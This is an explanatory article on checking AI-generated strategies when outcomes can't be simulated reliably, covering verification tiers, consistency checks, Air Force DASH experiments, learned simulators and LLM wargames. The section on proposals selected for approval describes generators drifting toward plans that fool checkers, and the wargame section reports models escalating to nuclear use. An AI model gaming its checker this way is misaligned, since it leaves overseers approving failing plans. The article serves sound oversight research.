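# Checking AI-generated strategies when no reliable simulator exists

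## Why strategies are harder to check than proofs or code

A strategy is a plan, or a rule for choosing actions, whose result depends on how other people, opponents or the world respond. AI systems now propose strategies for board games, military planning, medical treatment, business and public policy. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a programmer can run code against tests. People can rarely check a strategy in either way, because the responses that affect its result have not happened yet.

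The generator is the AI system that proposes strategies, and the checker is any person, program or AI that passes or rejects them. Ground truth is what would happen if someone carried out a strategy. A false pass is a strategy that the checker passes but that would fail.

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A generator proposes that the first player take one stick each turn until three or fewer remain, then take them all. This strategy wins about 89 percent of games against an opponent who moves at random, so a checker that tests it this way may well approve it. That would be a false pass, because an opponent who takes one stick on the first turn and afterwards always leaves a multiple of four beats the strategy every time. The first player can always win by taking one stick, then answering each of the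 opponent's moves so that the two moves together remove four, which leaves 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and finally 0 sticks after the first player's turns.

Suppose patients miss a fifth of a clinic's appointments, and an AI system proposes booking extra patients into every session and sending everyone a reminder the day before. Each measure sounds sensible alone, but if the reminders work, most of the extra patients will arrive, the waiting room will fill, and some people may stop using the clinic. No formal rule can settle whether the plan would work. The clinic would have to try it for months to find out, and if it rejects the plan, it will never know.

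### Three situations

How much a checker can establish depends on how well the rules are known. The stick game has exact rules and is small enough to solve, meaning that someone can work out the result of perfect play. Much larger games can also be solved. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved by computer that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw, although the game has about $10^{28}$ possible positions. If the opponent departs from an optimal line of play at any point, Takizawa's software can still secure at least a draw. This result covers every reply, so a checker doesn't need to guess how the opponent will play.

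Other games have equally exact rules but are too large, or have players who are too unpredictable, for that kind of analysis. Go has around $10^{170}$ legal positions. A program can confirm that every move is legal and play millions of test games, but it cannot check every possible reply. Faster computers will not remove the difficulty, because when chess and Go under Japanese rules are extended to boards of any size, the time a general method needs to decide who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board. A strategy with a long winning record can therefore still have an undiscovered weakness, and researchers have found such weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

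Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and all move at once, adds a second difficulty. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) estimates that its game tree has a size of about $10^{900}$, with between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of moves per turn. The number of players matters as much as the size. When two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. With seven players there is no such guarantee, because rivals can combine against one player. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes an agent called DORA that learned the version without negotiation only by playing against itself. When one agent trained on human games played against six copies of DORA, it did extremely poorly, which suggests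 that self-play can settle into patterns incompatible with how people usually play. A strategy's good result among one set of players may therefore be weak evidence of how it will do among another, even under the same rules.

In war, markets, medicine and policy, nobody has a complete list of what an adversary may do or an agreed way to calculate results from actions, so any simulator (a program or learned model that predicts what follows from a strategy's actions) is partly a guess. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) examines AI-generated business strategies whose outcomes are delayed, private or visible only through a proxy. The checker must then forecast the outcome, and nobody can grade that forecast until later.

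This makes the checker itself hard to test. Manchuliantsau tried a scoring program on 21 start-ups from 2012–2014 whose outcomes were already known. It ranked a success above a failure about 76 percent of the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 47 to 98 percent, so the result is consistent with the 50 percent expected from chance.

### The ladder of checks

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, sort the available checks into eight tiers. They use two criteria: whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and whether a system could pass it without the claim being true. Their survey concerns AI systems that do research, mostly in computing. Applied to strategies, the ladder looks like this:

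| Tier | Check | Example in the survey | What it could settle about a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier | Theorem proving | The value of a solved game; constraints that someone has stated exactly |
| II | Executable tests | Coding agents | Whether moves are legal and the budget adds up |
| III | Physical instrument or simulator | Robotic laboratories | Results of a trial, or of a simulator with a good record |
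| IV | Grounding in sources | Literature synthesis | Whether the facts behind the plan are real |
| V | Proxy reward or learned checker | Automated research loops | Resemblance to strategies that scored well before |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Human–AI collaboration | Whether an experienced person finds the plan convincing |
| VII | Weak signals between agents | Multi-agent systems | Whether several AI agents agree |
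| VIII | An AI model's own judgement | AI models as judges | Whether an AI model expects success |

An automatic test is a more reliable check than an expert because persuasive writing doesn't affect its result. An expert may know far more about the problem than the test covers and still accept a bad plan because it is well written.

The decisive question about a strategy is whether it would work given how others respond, and that question usually falls in the lower half of the table. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. An AI system that designs a clinical trial cannot check its prediction against the trial's outcome, because nobody has run the trial, and the prediction is supposed to help decide whether to run it. A reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the reasoning is coherent, but the conclusion may still be wrong.

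Tier III deserves some suspicion here. A circuit simulator rests on well-tested physics, whereas a simulator of voters or enemy commanders rests on assumptions about people, so ranking them equally would overstate the second's reliability. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that learned models that stand in for physical systems shift the checking elsewhere but don't remove the need for it.

They also stress that the ladder grades individual claims, and one system's output can contain claims from several tiers. For example, a program can confirm that the clinic's new timetable fits the available rooms and staff, and a manager who sees that confirmation may also trust the plan's claim about patients, which nothing has checked.

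Two other papers draw nearly the same line between what can and cannot be reliably checked. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a checker's approvals must track ground truth, it must take far less computation to run than the generator, and a generator trained against it must not be able to systematically get false claims approved. The paper says such checkers exist today only for formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games. The rules of Go determine who won a game, but they don't establish whether a strategy will win the next one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that complete verification is possible only for properties that someone can specify formally, which excludes open-world questions such as diagnosis. Even a proof assistant checks only the proof, not whether the formal statement captures what its author meant.

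The best measurement of how far expert judgement can make up for the lack of a reliable check comes from research ideas, which, like strategies, look good or bad on paper well before anyone tries them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model, and reviewers scored the results. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the study, reports that the AI ideas led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83 before execution and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 afterwards. That final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the study does not show that the AI ideas were worse, but it does show that their lead disappeared. Careless execution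 is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers changed only experimental details, about three per project. The human ideas' score barely changed, which suggests that the experts judged other experts' proposals fairly well and overrated the AI ones.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who research AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), have argued at length over whether evaluating a proposal is easier than producing one. They were considering whether people could hand alignment research itself to AI systems and then judge the results. A minister or a general with an AI-generated plan faces much the same problem.

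Christiano holds that evaluating work is easier than producing it in almost every field, and cites ordinary research and development as evidence. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce it. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is far easier than inventing it. The checker can also leave the search for flaws to other AI systems, because finding a security hole in a large program may be very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. If a proposal is too obscure to judge, the checker can ask for a clearer one.

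Complexity theory seems to support this view, but the comparison applies poorly to strategies. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces one version of the gap between generating and verifying to the distinction between P and NP. For many problems, a solution is quick to check but appears to take far longer to find. (Most computer scientists believe this gap is real, though nobody has proved it.) A filled-in sudoku, for example, can be checked from the grid alone. Checking that a strategy wins means accounting for every possible reply, and outside special cases like the stick game, no short piece of evidence covers them all.

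Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, raises the more basic objection that in most fields, most of the expertise lies in knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and a checker needs that expertise as much as a generator does. Thorough research into any household object, for example, will usually reveal faults that the buyer never thought to look for and would have paid to avoid. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth adds that nobody can write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best one for the buyer's long-term values. Even a formal proof would rest on assumptions about those values that the buyer could not confirm. In another example, closer to strategy, a hundred workers build an expensive product that gets a single launch, and it fails. The worker who made one backup connector may be unable to say, even in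 hindsight, whether that part was sound. Similarly, the planners of a failed campaign or reform often can't tell whether their own part of the plan was sound.

Several people replied that Wentworth had refuted the claim that checking is easy, when the claim was only that it is easier than generating. They noted that a person can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to build one. Others pointed out that some properties being hard to check does not mean all the important ones are. Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough if the system is deadly without it. That seems right for strategies with severe consequences, where a plan can fail by missing a single condition.

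*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that most studies report verification to be easier than generation, but that these studies all supply the standard to verify against. Models do worse when they have to write the standard themselves. Their rubrics fall well short of those written by people, and they have more trouble forming a rubric than applying one. The paper also cites a software study with the opposite result, in which models were better at writing rules for judging a program's output than at telling which such rules were correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking its own answers.

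Christiano's view therefore applies when someone can state the standard in advance, and Wentworth's applies when stating it takes most of the effort. For example, the clinic can say in advance that no room may hold two patients at once, but it may not think to ask whether the reminders would undermine the overbooking.

### Proposals selected for approval

Checking becomes harder when the generator optimises for the checker's approval. In a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about automating alignment research, Wentworth objected that optimising for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

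Suppose a generator writes 1,000 plans, of which 20 would work. A fairly good checker passes 90 percent of the working plans and 5 percent of the failing ones, so it approves 18 good plans and 49 bad ones. Because working plans are rare, 73 percent of its approvals are false passes. Now suppose the generator revises its failing plans to resemble those that passed before, until half of them pass. The checker then approves 490 bad plans and the same 18 good ones, and the share of false passes rises above 96 percent. This can happen without any change to the checker or any intent to deceive, as long as the generator keeps the revisions that win approval.

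Human proposals also contain mistakes, but an honest author is trying to make the plan work, so the mistakes aren't concentrated where the reviewer is least likely to look. Christiano accepts that a quick evaluation is easier to fool than to satisfy, but expects doing good work to become the easier way to win approval as evaluation gets longer and informed critics point out flaws. For strategies, this depends on whether anyone can spot the flaws by reading the plan. However, a generator can easily replace a rejected plan, so a strict checker can reject many good strategies to avoid approving one disastrous one.

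### The order of the checks

A sensible way to check an AI-generated strategy is to start with exact checks that take little effort, first confirming that the plan is possible and consistent with itself. Next come simulator runs, with allowance for the places where the simulator departs from reality, and then estimates from records collected while people followed some other strategy. A search for the opponent's best reply can then expose weaknesses that average results hide. For the questions still open, a second AI can judge whether the strategy would be likely to work, provided its users account for errors it shares with the generator and for verdicts that change when it judges the same case again. Throughout, limiting how hard the generator may search for a high score helps keep that score meaningful. The last check is a trial in stages, small and reversible at first, with a decision before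 each stage on whether to continue.

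## Checking that a plan is possible and consistent

A checker can rule out some plans without predicting how an opponent or a patient would respond. A plan may need more fuel than there is, put one crew in two places at once, break a law, or rely in its fifth step on supplies that its second step used up. The checker can find these faults by comparing the plan with known facts and its steps with each other. Passing this check shows only that a plan is possible, not that it is good.

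### Resources, time, place and law

The checker first breaks the plan into steps. For each step it records who acts, where, when the step starts and ends, what it uses up, and what must already be true for it to begin. A short program can then add up the use of each resource over time, check that each journey allows enough time for the distance at the vehicle's speed, and look for people or equipment with overlapping duties. It also goes through the steps in sequence to confirm that whatever each step needs has been supplied and that no other step has removed it in the meantime.

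Suppose an AI system proposes delivering 30 tonnes of water to a flooded town between 6:00 and 18:00, using three trucks that carry four tonnes each. The town is 90 kilometres from the depot, the trucks average 45 kilometres an hour, and loading and unloading take half an hour each. A truck can arrive at 8:30 and again at 13:30, but its third load would not arrive until 18:30. With two loads each, the three trucks can deliver only 24 tonnes by 18:00, so the plan is impossible. If the plan also has the trucks refuel in the afternoon on a road that it closes to traffic at noon, two of its steps contradict each other.

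These checks pass a bad plan when the facts behind them are wrong. If the flood has slowed the trucks to 20 kilometres an hour and the checker still uses 45, it will approve a revised plan to deliver 24 tonnes, but the town will get only 12.

Legal limits are harder to put into a program, because somebody has to notice that a rule applies. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law wrote checklists based on international humanitarian law, which limits what armed forces may do in war. Three AI models then applied the checklists and decided by majority vote. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with 92 percent of the legal constraints that applied and mentioned 90 percent of them. The worst, the small Llama-3.2-3B, complied with 31 percent and mentioned 25 percent.

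Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly break rules because they fail to recognise them. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since a more capable model would probably do better at both tasks anyway. Still, having the generator list the applicable rules before it plans takes little effort and lets a lawyer check the list for gaps. The scores also warrant some caution, because all three AI judges were among the nine models under test.

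Some legal questions also need a forecast. A map can show whether a target is a hospital, but deciding whether an attack is proportionate means weighing its expected military advantage against the civilian harm it is likely to cause. Disproportionate force was the most common kind of violation in the study, making up 38 percent of the total.

### Stating assumptions and predictions

A checker can compare only what a plan states explicitly. Nothing in the clinic's plan to overbook sessions and send reminders was impossible, but requiring the generator to write down its numbers could reveal a contradiction. Suppose the clinic can see 40 patients a day, and the generator proposes booking 50 on the assumption that a fifth will still miss their appointments. It also predicts that the reminders will halve the share of missed appointments to a tenth, which means 45 patients would arrive. The two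 figures for missed appointments contradict each other, and the checker can see this without knowing how patients behave. Booking 44 patients would at least be consistent with the prediction, since about 40 would arrive.

It helps to ask the generator at what value each assumption would make the plan fail. If the clinic can cope with 42 patients on a busy day, 44 bookings are safe as long as at least 4.5 percent of patients miss their appointments. The plan would fail for this reason only if the reminders reduced missed appointments much more than predicted.

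The generator should also make predictions that people can check long before the final result, for example that patients will miss between 8 and 12 percent of appointments in the second week. It should also list signs of failure, such as more than 42 patients arriving on three days in one fortnight. If nobody writes these down before the plan starts, its supporters can later explain almost any result as a temporary difficulty.

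The generator may still leave out the assumption that matters most, or make predictions so vague that they cannot fail. One way to find a missing assumption is to suppose that every listed one is false and ask whether the plan would still work. If it seems that it would, the list is missing whatever the plan depends on. An article in War on the Rocks on AI in military headquarters warns that weak assumptions may become harder to spot as models improve, because more coherent writing can hide them. It adds that, for an officer, quickly reviewing a polished plan is a very different task from building one from scratch.

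### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with human staff in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, six companies and one military team built software that matched weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action (alternative plans for the same task) in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that some of the AI plans were not completely viable and that their errors were subtle.

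The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports a general's example in which a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a weapon can be available, within range and right for the target, so a checker that tests only those three things would pass the plan.

Human planners made mistakes too, and the software was about as accurate as they were, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, which suggests that one missing factor was making many plans invalid. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid,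 1,800 are not. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours to read them all, so only software can do the first round of checking.

DASH-3, in autumn 2025, covered whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best AI system reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity" and that the tools took less than a minute. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

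The Air Force judged the plans itself. In its account, it does not say who the judges were, how they scored the plans, how many plans there were, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The precision of the 97 percent figure depends on the number of plans. If the best system had produced only 30 plans and 29 had passed, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 83 to almost 100 percent. The 97 percent is also the best result among several systems, and Henley gives no rates for the others.

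It is only partly clear what "viable" covered. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the AI plans accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and which forces would operate together. War on the Rocks explains the term as meaning that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. In BidNet Direct's copy of the request for proposals, which GovernmentContracts.us (2025) dates to July 2025, the Air Force asks how fast and error-free the decisions are, how many opportunities the team misses, and how confident the operator feels. Like those two descriptions, its list of questions does not include whether the plan would defeat an enemy who responds to it.

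The comparison with people also depended heavily on preparation, which Ohlund discussed in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets of weapon performance. The company behind the 97 percent result had standardized all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material for its software. The human planners had to absorb unfamiliar data under deliberate time pressure, on problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience.

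So the gap between 97 and 48 percent is partly because the software was well prepared and the people were poorly prepared. It still shows that software can apply a long list of constraints without missing any, which the human planners often failed to do. But a company can introduce a mistake when it cleans the data, and a checker that uses the same cleaned tables will not find it. It is safest for the checker to take its facts from the original documents.

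The experiment was a weak test of the error the general had described after DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the event, called it a key focus in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. One participant said some of the AI plans were about 80 percent solutions and gave planners a good starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

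The Air Force has since begun to join such steps. In May 2026 it ran an experiment called MASH, in which separate AI tools identified objects of interest, matched capabilities to them and generated courses of action. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that decisions had become much faster but that data analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further DASH experiment's findings on workload and on cooperation between the Air Force and the Space Force. A check after each step matters more when tools are chained. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time.

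A plan can meet every constraint in these experiments and still lose. Taking one stick each turn in the stick game is always legal, and so 100 percent viable, but it loses to a good opponent. Similarly, a bomber may have enough fuel and a suitable weapon for a route that the enemy can predict and block. The enemy can also corrupt the facts the feasibility check relies on, using methods such as the decoy formations and false signals War on the Rocks mentions. Planners therefore need to test a viable plan against simulated opponents as well.

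### Consistency checks without ground truth

Sometimes an AI system gives only a judgement, such as a 70 percent chance that a plan will succeed, and the checker has no quantities to add up. The checker can still ask the system related questions whose true answers must be consistent with each other, even though nobody knows those answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for AI systems whose decisions people cannot grade. For example, a football team must get through the group stage to win a tournament, so if a model gives it a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of getting through, at least one figure must be wrong, though the checker cannot tell which.

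In general, the checker needs a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their true answers. A model $f$ is consistent if its own answers always obey the same rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\implies Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

Some rules require the answer to stay the same when the question changes in an irrelevant way. Others require it to change in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. A violation proves that there is an error, but the model can still be wrong even if it passes every test.

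Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. The rating should also stay about the same after the program plays the move it rates best. In one position from a master-level game, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to 0 after the move it recommended, which gave White a chance of checkmate.

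Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. Finding no such errors on randomly chosen questions is therefore weak evidence that a strong system has none.

The researchers wrote 380 questions about future events and checked whether forecasts from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, followed four rules. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

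| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event happens and that it does not must add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, must do so in forecasts for later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two events must obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

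In a test that repeated the same question, random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

The last row looks worse than it is because its test was stricter. Bayes' rule requires $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)$ to equal $P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$, since both are the chance that A and B happen together. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 reached the threshold, whereas the first rule allowed a gap of 0.2. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) replaces these separate scales with general measures that work for every logical rule. One is based on arbitrage, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. For example, if a model gives a 60 percent chance that a bridge will hold and a 60 percent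 chance that it will not, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome that pays one dollar, charging 60 cents for each. They would collect $1.20 and pay out only one dollar.

The legal tests used both kinds of rule. In one, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the criminal records and asked again. A worse record should never help a suspect, but in 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model refused bail at first but granted it after the record got worse. In the other test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

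A checker can apply the same method to strategies. If it rewords the goal or lists the candidate plans in a different order, the generator should choose the same plan. If it mirrors the map along with every road, base and unit, the recommended route should be mirrored too. And if the planner gets an extra tanker aircraft, the estimated chance of success should not fall, because the planner could leave the tanker on the ground.

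That last rule holds only if the opponent doesn't know about the addition. An army with an open line of retreat has more options than one without, but an enemy who sees the route may attack more boldly, expecting the army to give way. The true chance of success can then fall, and a drop in the estimate would not be an error. Fluri and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that their method does not account for forecasts that affect the outcome they predict. For example, a commander might cancel a plan because the model predicts it will fail.

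A model can also pass the checks with uninformative forecasts, since answering 50 percent to every question satisfies the rules on negation, rewording and Bayes' rule. Better performance on one rule does not carry over to the others. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 percent. A checker should therefore hide some of its rules from the generator.

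## Testing a strategy in a partly trusted simulator

Once a plan has passed the feasibility checks, a simulator predicts how an opponent, a patient or a market will respond to it. The simulator calculates a new situation from the current one and the plan's next action, and repeats this until the plan ends. The checker runs each plan many times with different chance events and compares the results. For strategies, these results can usually be only partly trusted.

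### How a simulator misleads

The simplest fault is a missing mechanism. Suppose the clinic builds a simulator in which a fifth of patients miss their appointments whatever the clinic does. The plan to book 50 patients a day and send reminders will look sound in the simulator, because about 40 will always arrive. More runs will not reveal the problem, because the simulator leaves out the effect of reminders on attendance.

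A simulator trained on records may also predict well only for the actions in those records. If the clinic has never booked more than 42 patients a day, its records don't show how people behave when it books 50. The simulator will still produce a figure for 50, but the output won't indicate that the figure is a guess.

Searching for the best plan makes such errors more harmful. Suppose a simulator of the flooded region leaves out the time needed to cross bridges. A person who draws up one route by hand will get a slightly optimistic estimate, but a generator that tries a thousand routes and keeps the fastest will tend to return one with many bridges, because the error makes those routes look fast. The winning plan can therefore miss its predicted result by much more than a typical plan would.

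### Engineered and learned simulators

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a standard for deciding when a learned simulator's results should count as evidence, and applies it to self-driving cars. Engineers who build a conventional driving simulator write its sensor models and traffic logic themselves, and can compare each part with physics or with recorded drives. The simulator still differs from reality, but they can measure and report the difference. A learned simulator, often called a world model, generates video of what would follow from a driver's actions. It produces futures that nobody has recorded, so there is often nothing to compare them with.

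Such a model learns $p(o'\mid o,a)$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ given the current observation $o$ and the action $a$. Its examples come mostly from human drivers, who rarely swerve or brake in unusual ways. A new driving program may do both, and the model's predictions there are extrapolations. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. (The same gap limits estimates made from past records without any simulator.)

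Their standard has five levels, and a simulator must meet each one before it can claim the next.

| Level | What someone must show | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The simulated world looks realistic and stable | No conclusion about a strategy |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | The simulator responds to the strategy, perhaps wrongly |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator refuses other cases | Verdicts inside those limits |
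| L3 | People can trace a failure at the limits to the simulator or to the strategy | An explanation of failures, but no verdicts outside the limits |
| L4 | Success in simulation predicts success in reality within the limits | Use of the verdict as evidence of safety |

Oefinger and colleagues applied parts of the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. Vista's video was more realistic on both measures of visual quality, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33 percent of clips, compared with 54 percent for Epona and 12.5 percent expected by chance. Vista's average path error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. Choosing a simulator by its appearance would therefore have meant choosing the one that followed commands less well. The errors were measured against the commanded path, not the motion of a real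 car, so these times show only how long each model followed its commands.

The paper says the gap between a learned simulator and reality can't be measured. That seems too strong, since L4 itself requires someone to measure the gap by carrying out strategies in both the simulator and the real world. Being able to make that comparison matters more than how the simulator was built. Even for an engineered war simulator, there may be no real battles to test its enemy commander against.

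Language models can also serve as learned simulators, if someone describes a situation and asks what a given action would change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, tested eleven models this way on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, ally and fight. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a treasury or one civilisation's attitude to another, and ran it on with and without the change. That gave them the true effect $d$, which they compared with the model's predicted effect $\hat d$:

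$$\text{Capture}=1-\frac{\sum|\hat d-d|}{\sum|d|}$$

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. For the size of effects, a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0. All eleven models scored below 0 in the main setting, and nine scored below −0.3, so a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate. Randomness in the game limited the best achievable score to about 0.39, but it doesn't explain the negative scores. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after dummy changes that had little or no effect as after real ones.

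GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting ordinary quantities such as economic output, scored −0.25 on predicting the effects of changes, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model can predict what a strategy will do. Such a simulator may help to tell whether a measure would do good or harm, but choosing between two helpful measures requires predicting the size of each effect, which the models did worst.

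### SimVerity and the 240 lights

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured how often a simulator's approval holds in reality, in a much easier setting than war or medicine. They ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, with a camera watching the lights. The quantity they wanted is the share of approvals that are false passes:

$$\text{False clearance risk}=\Pr[\text{fails in reality}\mid\text{passes in the simulator}]$$

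Before each session, the researchers tested whether the camera could detect if a light was on or off. If it couldn't, perhaps because of strong daylight, they recorded no verdict instead of counting the trial as agreement. They also set the delay between command and check in advance, because a light that takes 0.2 seconds to go out would fail a check after 0.1 seconds but pass one after 1 second.

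All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. The camera recorded failures in 42 of them (17.5 percent), all involving lights that were still on a quarter of a second or less after a command to turn off. The home's own software reported the wrong state in 20 trials. Once the lights had time to settle, none of the 240 trials had failed. Whether a trial counted as a success therefore depended on what the researchers observed and when. A military plan or a reform can similarly reach its goal after a dangerous period that a simulator's final score leaves out.

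A second simulator did not help. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of the trials in it, and its results matched the first simulator's in every case that both could evaluate. It ran in time steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Requiring a pass in both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, but only because those 40 trials dropped out. Both simulators missed the same problem, which only the camera revealed.

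Past failures helped predict new ones. From earlier trials, the researchers estimated a failure risk for each type of command, then tested those estimates, unchanged, on a lamp that a door sensor switched on and off. They had never physically measured that arrangement, and the approvals came from the home's software instead of the simulator. The estimates beat a simpler baseline in all eleven sessions. However, in the second batch of eight sessions, held under controlled lighting, a table of past delays for each device beat the estimates in seven.

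These measurements do not carry over easily to other sites. Two other sites had no failures in reported or settled state, because their devices reported a change only after confirming it. Their cameras were also too slow to judge the shortest delays. An approval can fail for one lamp in six at short delays, even though a lamp does not try to defeat the command as an adversary would, so a simulator of an adversary deserves less trust until someone has tested it.

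### Wargames played by language models

When a strategy's outcome depends on how people respond, researchers sometimes have language models play those people, so the simulator is also AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

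Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. Full strategic war occurred three times, twice because the game's random accidents escalated a lesser attack or threat. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing.

The game's design explains part of this result. A side won by gaining enough territory, and the side that acted more aggressively in a turn usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression. One scenario included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that escalates under these conditions may be playing the game well. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure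 from the effects of the rest of the scenario. But the design cannot be the whole explanation, because the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. They see a wargame as a method for studying human judgement under pressure, and consider it a category error to treat one as a search for the best move. They also expect models to escalate, because writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about ending a crisis. Payne accepts that the models need calibration against human reasoning, but thinks that once calibrated they could explore far more crises than human players can.

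The objection is strongest when the real opponent is a person. If a plan succeeds in 80 of 100 games against a language model, that success rate measures how the plan performs against that model. It is evidence about a foreign government only if the model has a record of accurately predicting what such governments do. The games are more directly relevant if the opponent will rely on a similar AI system.

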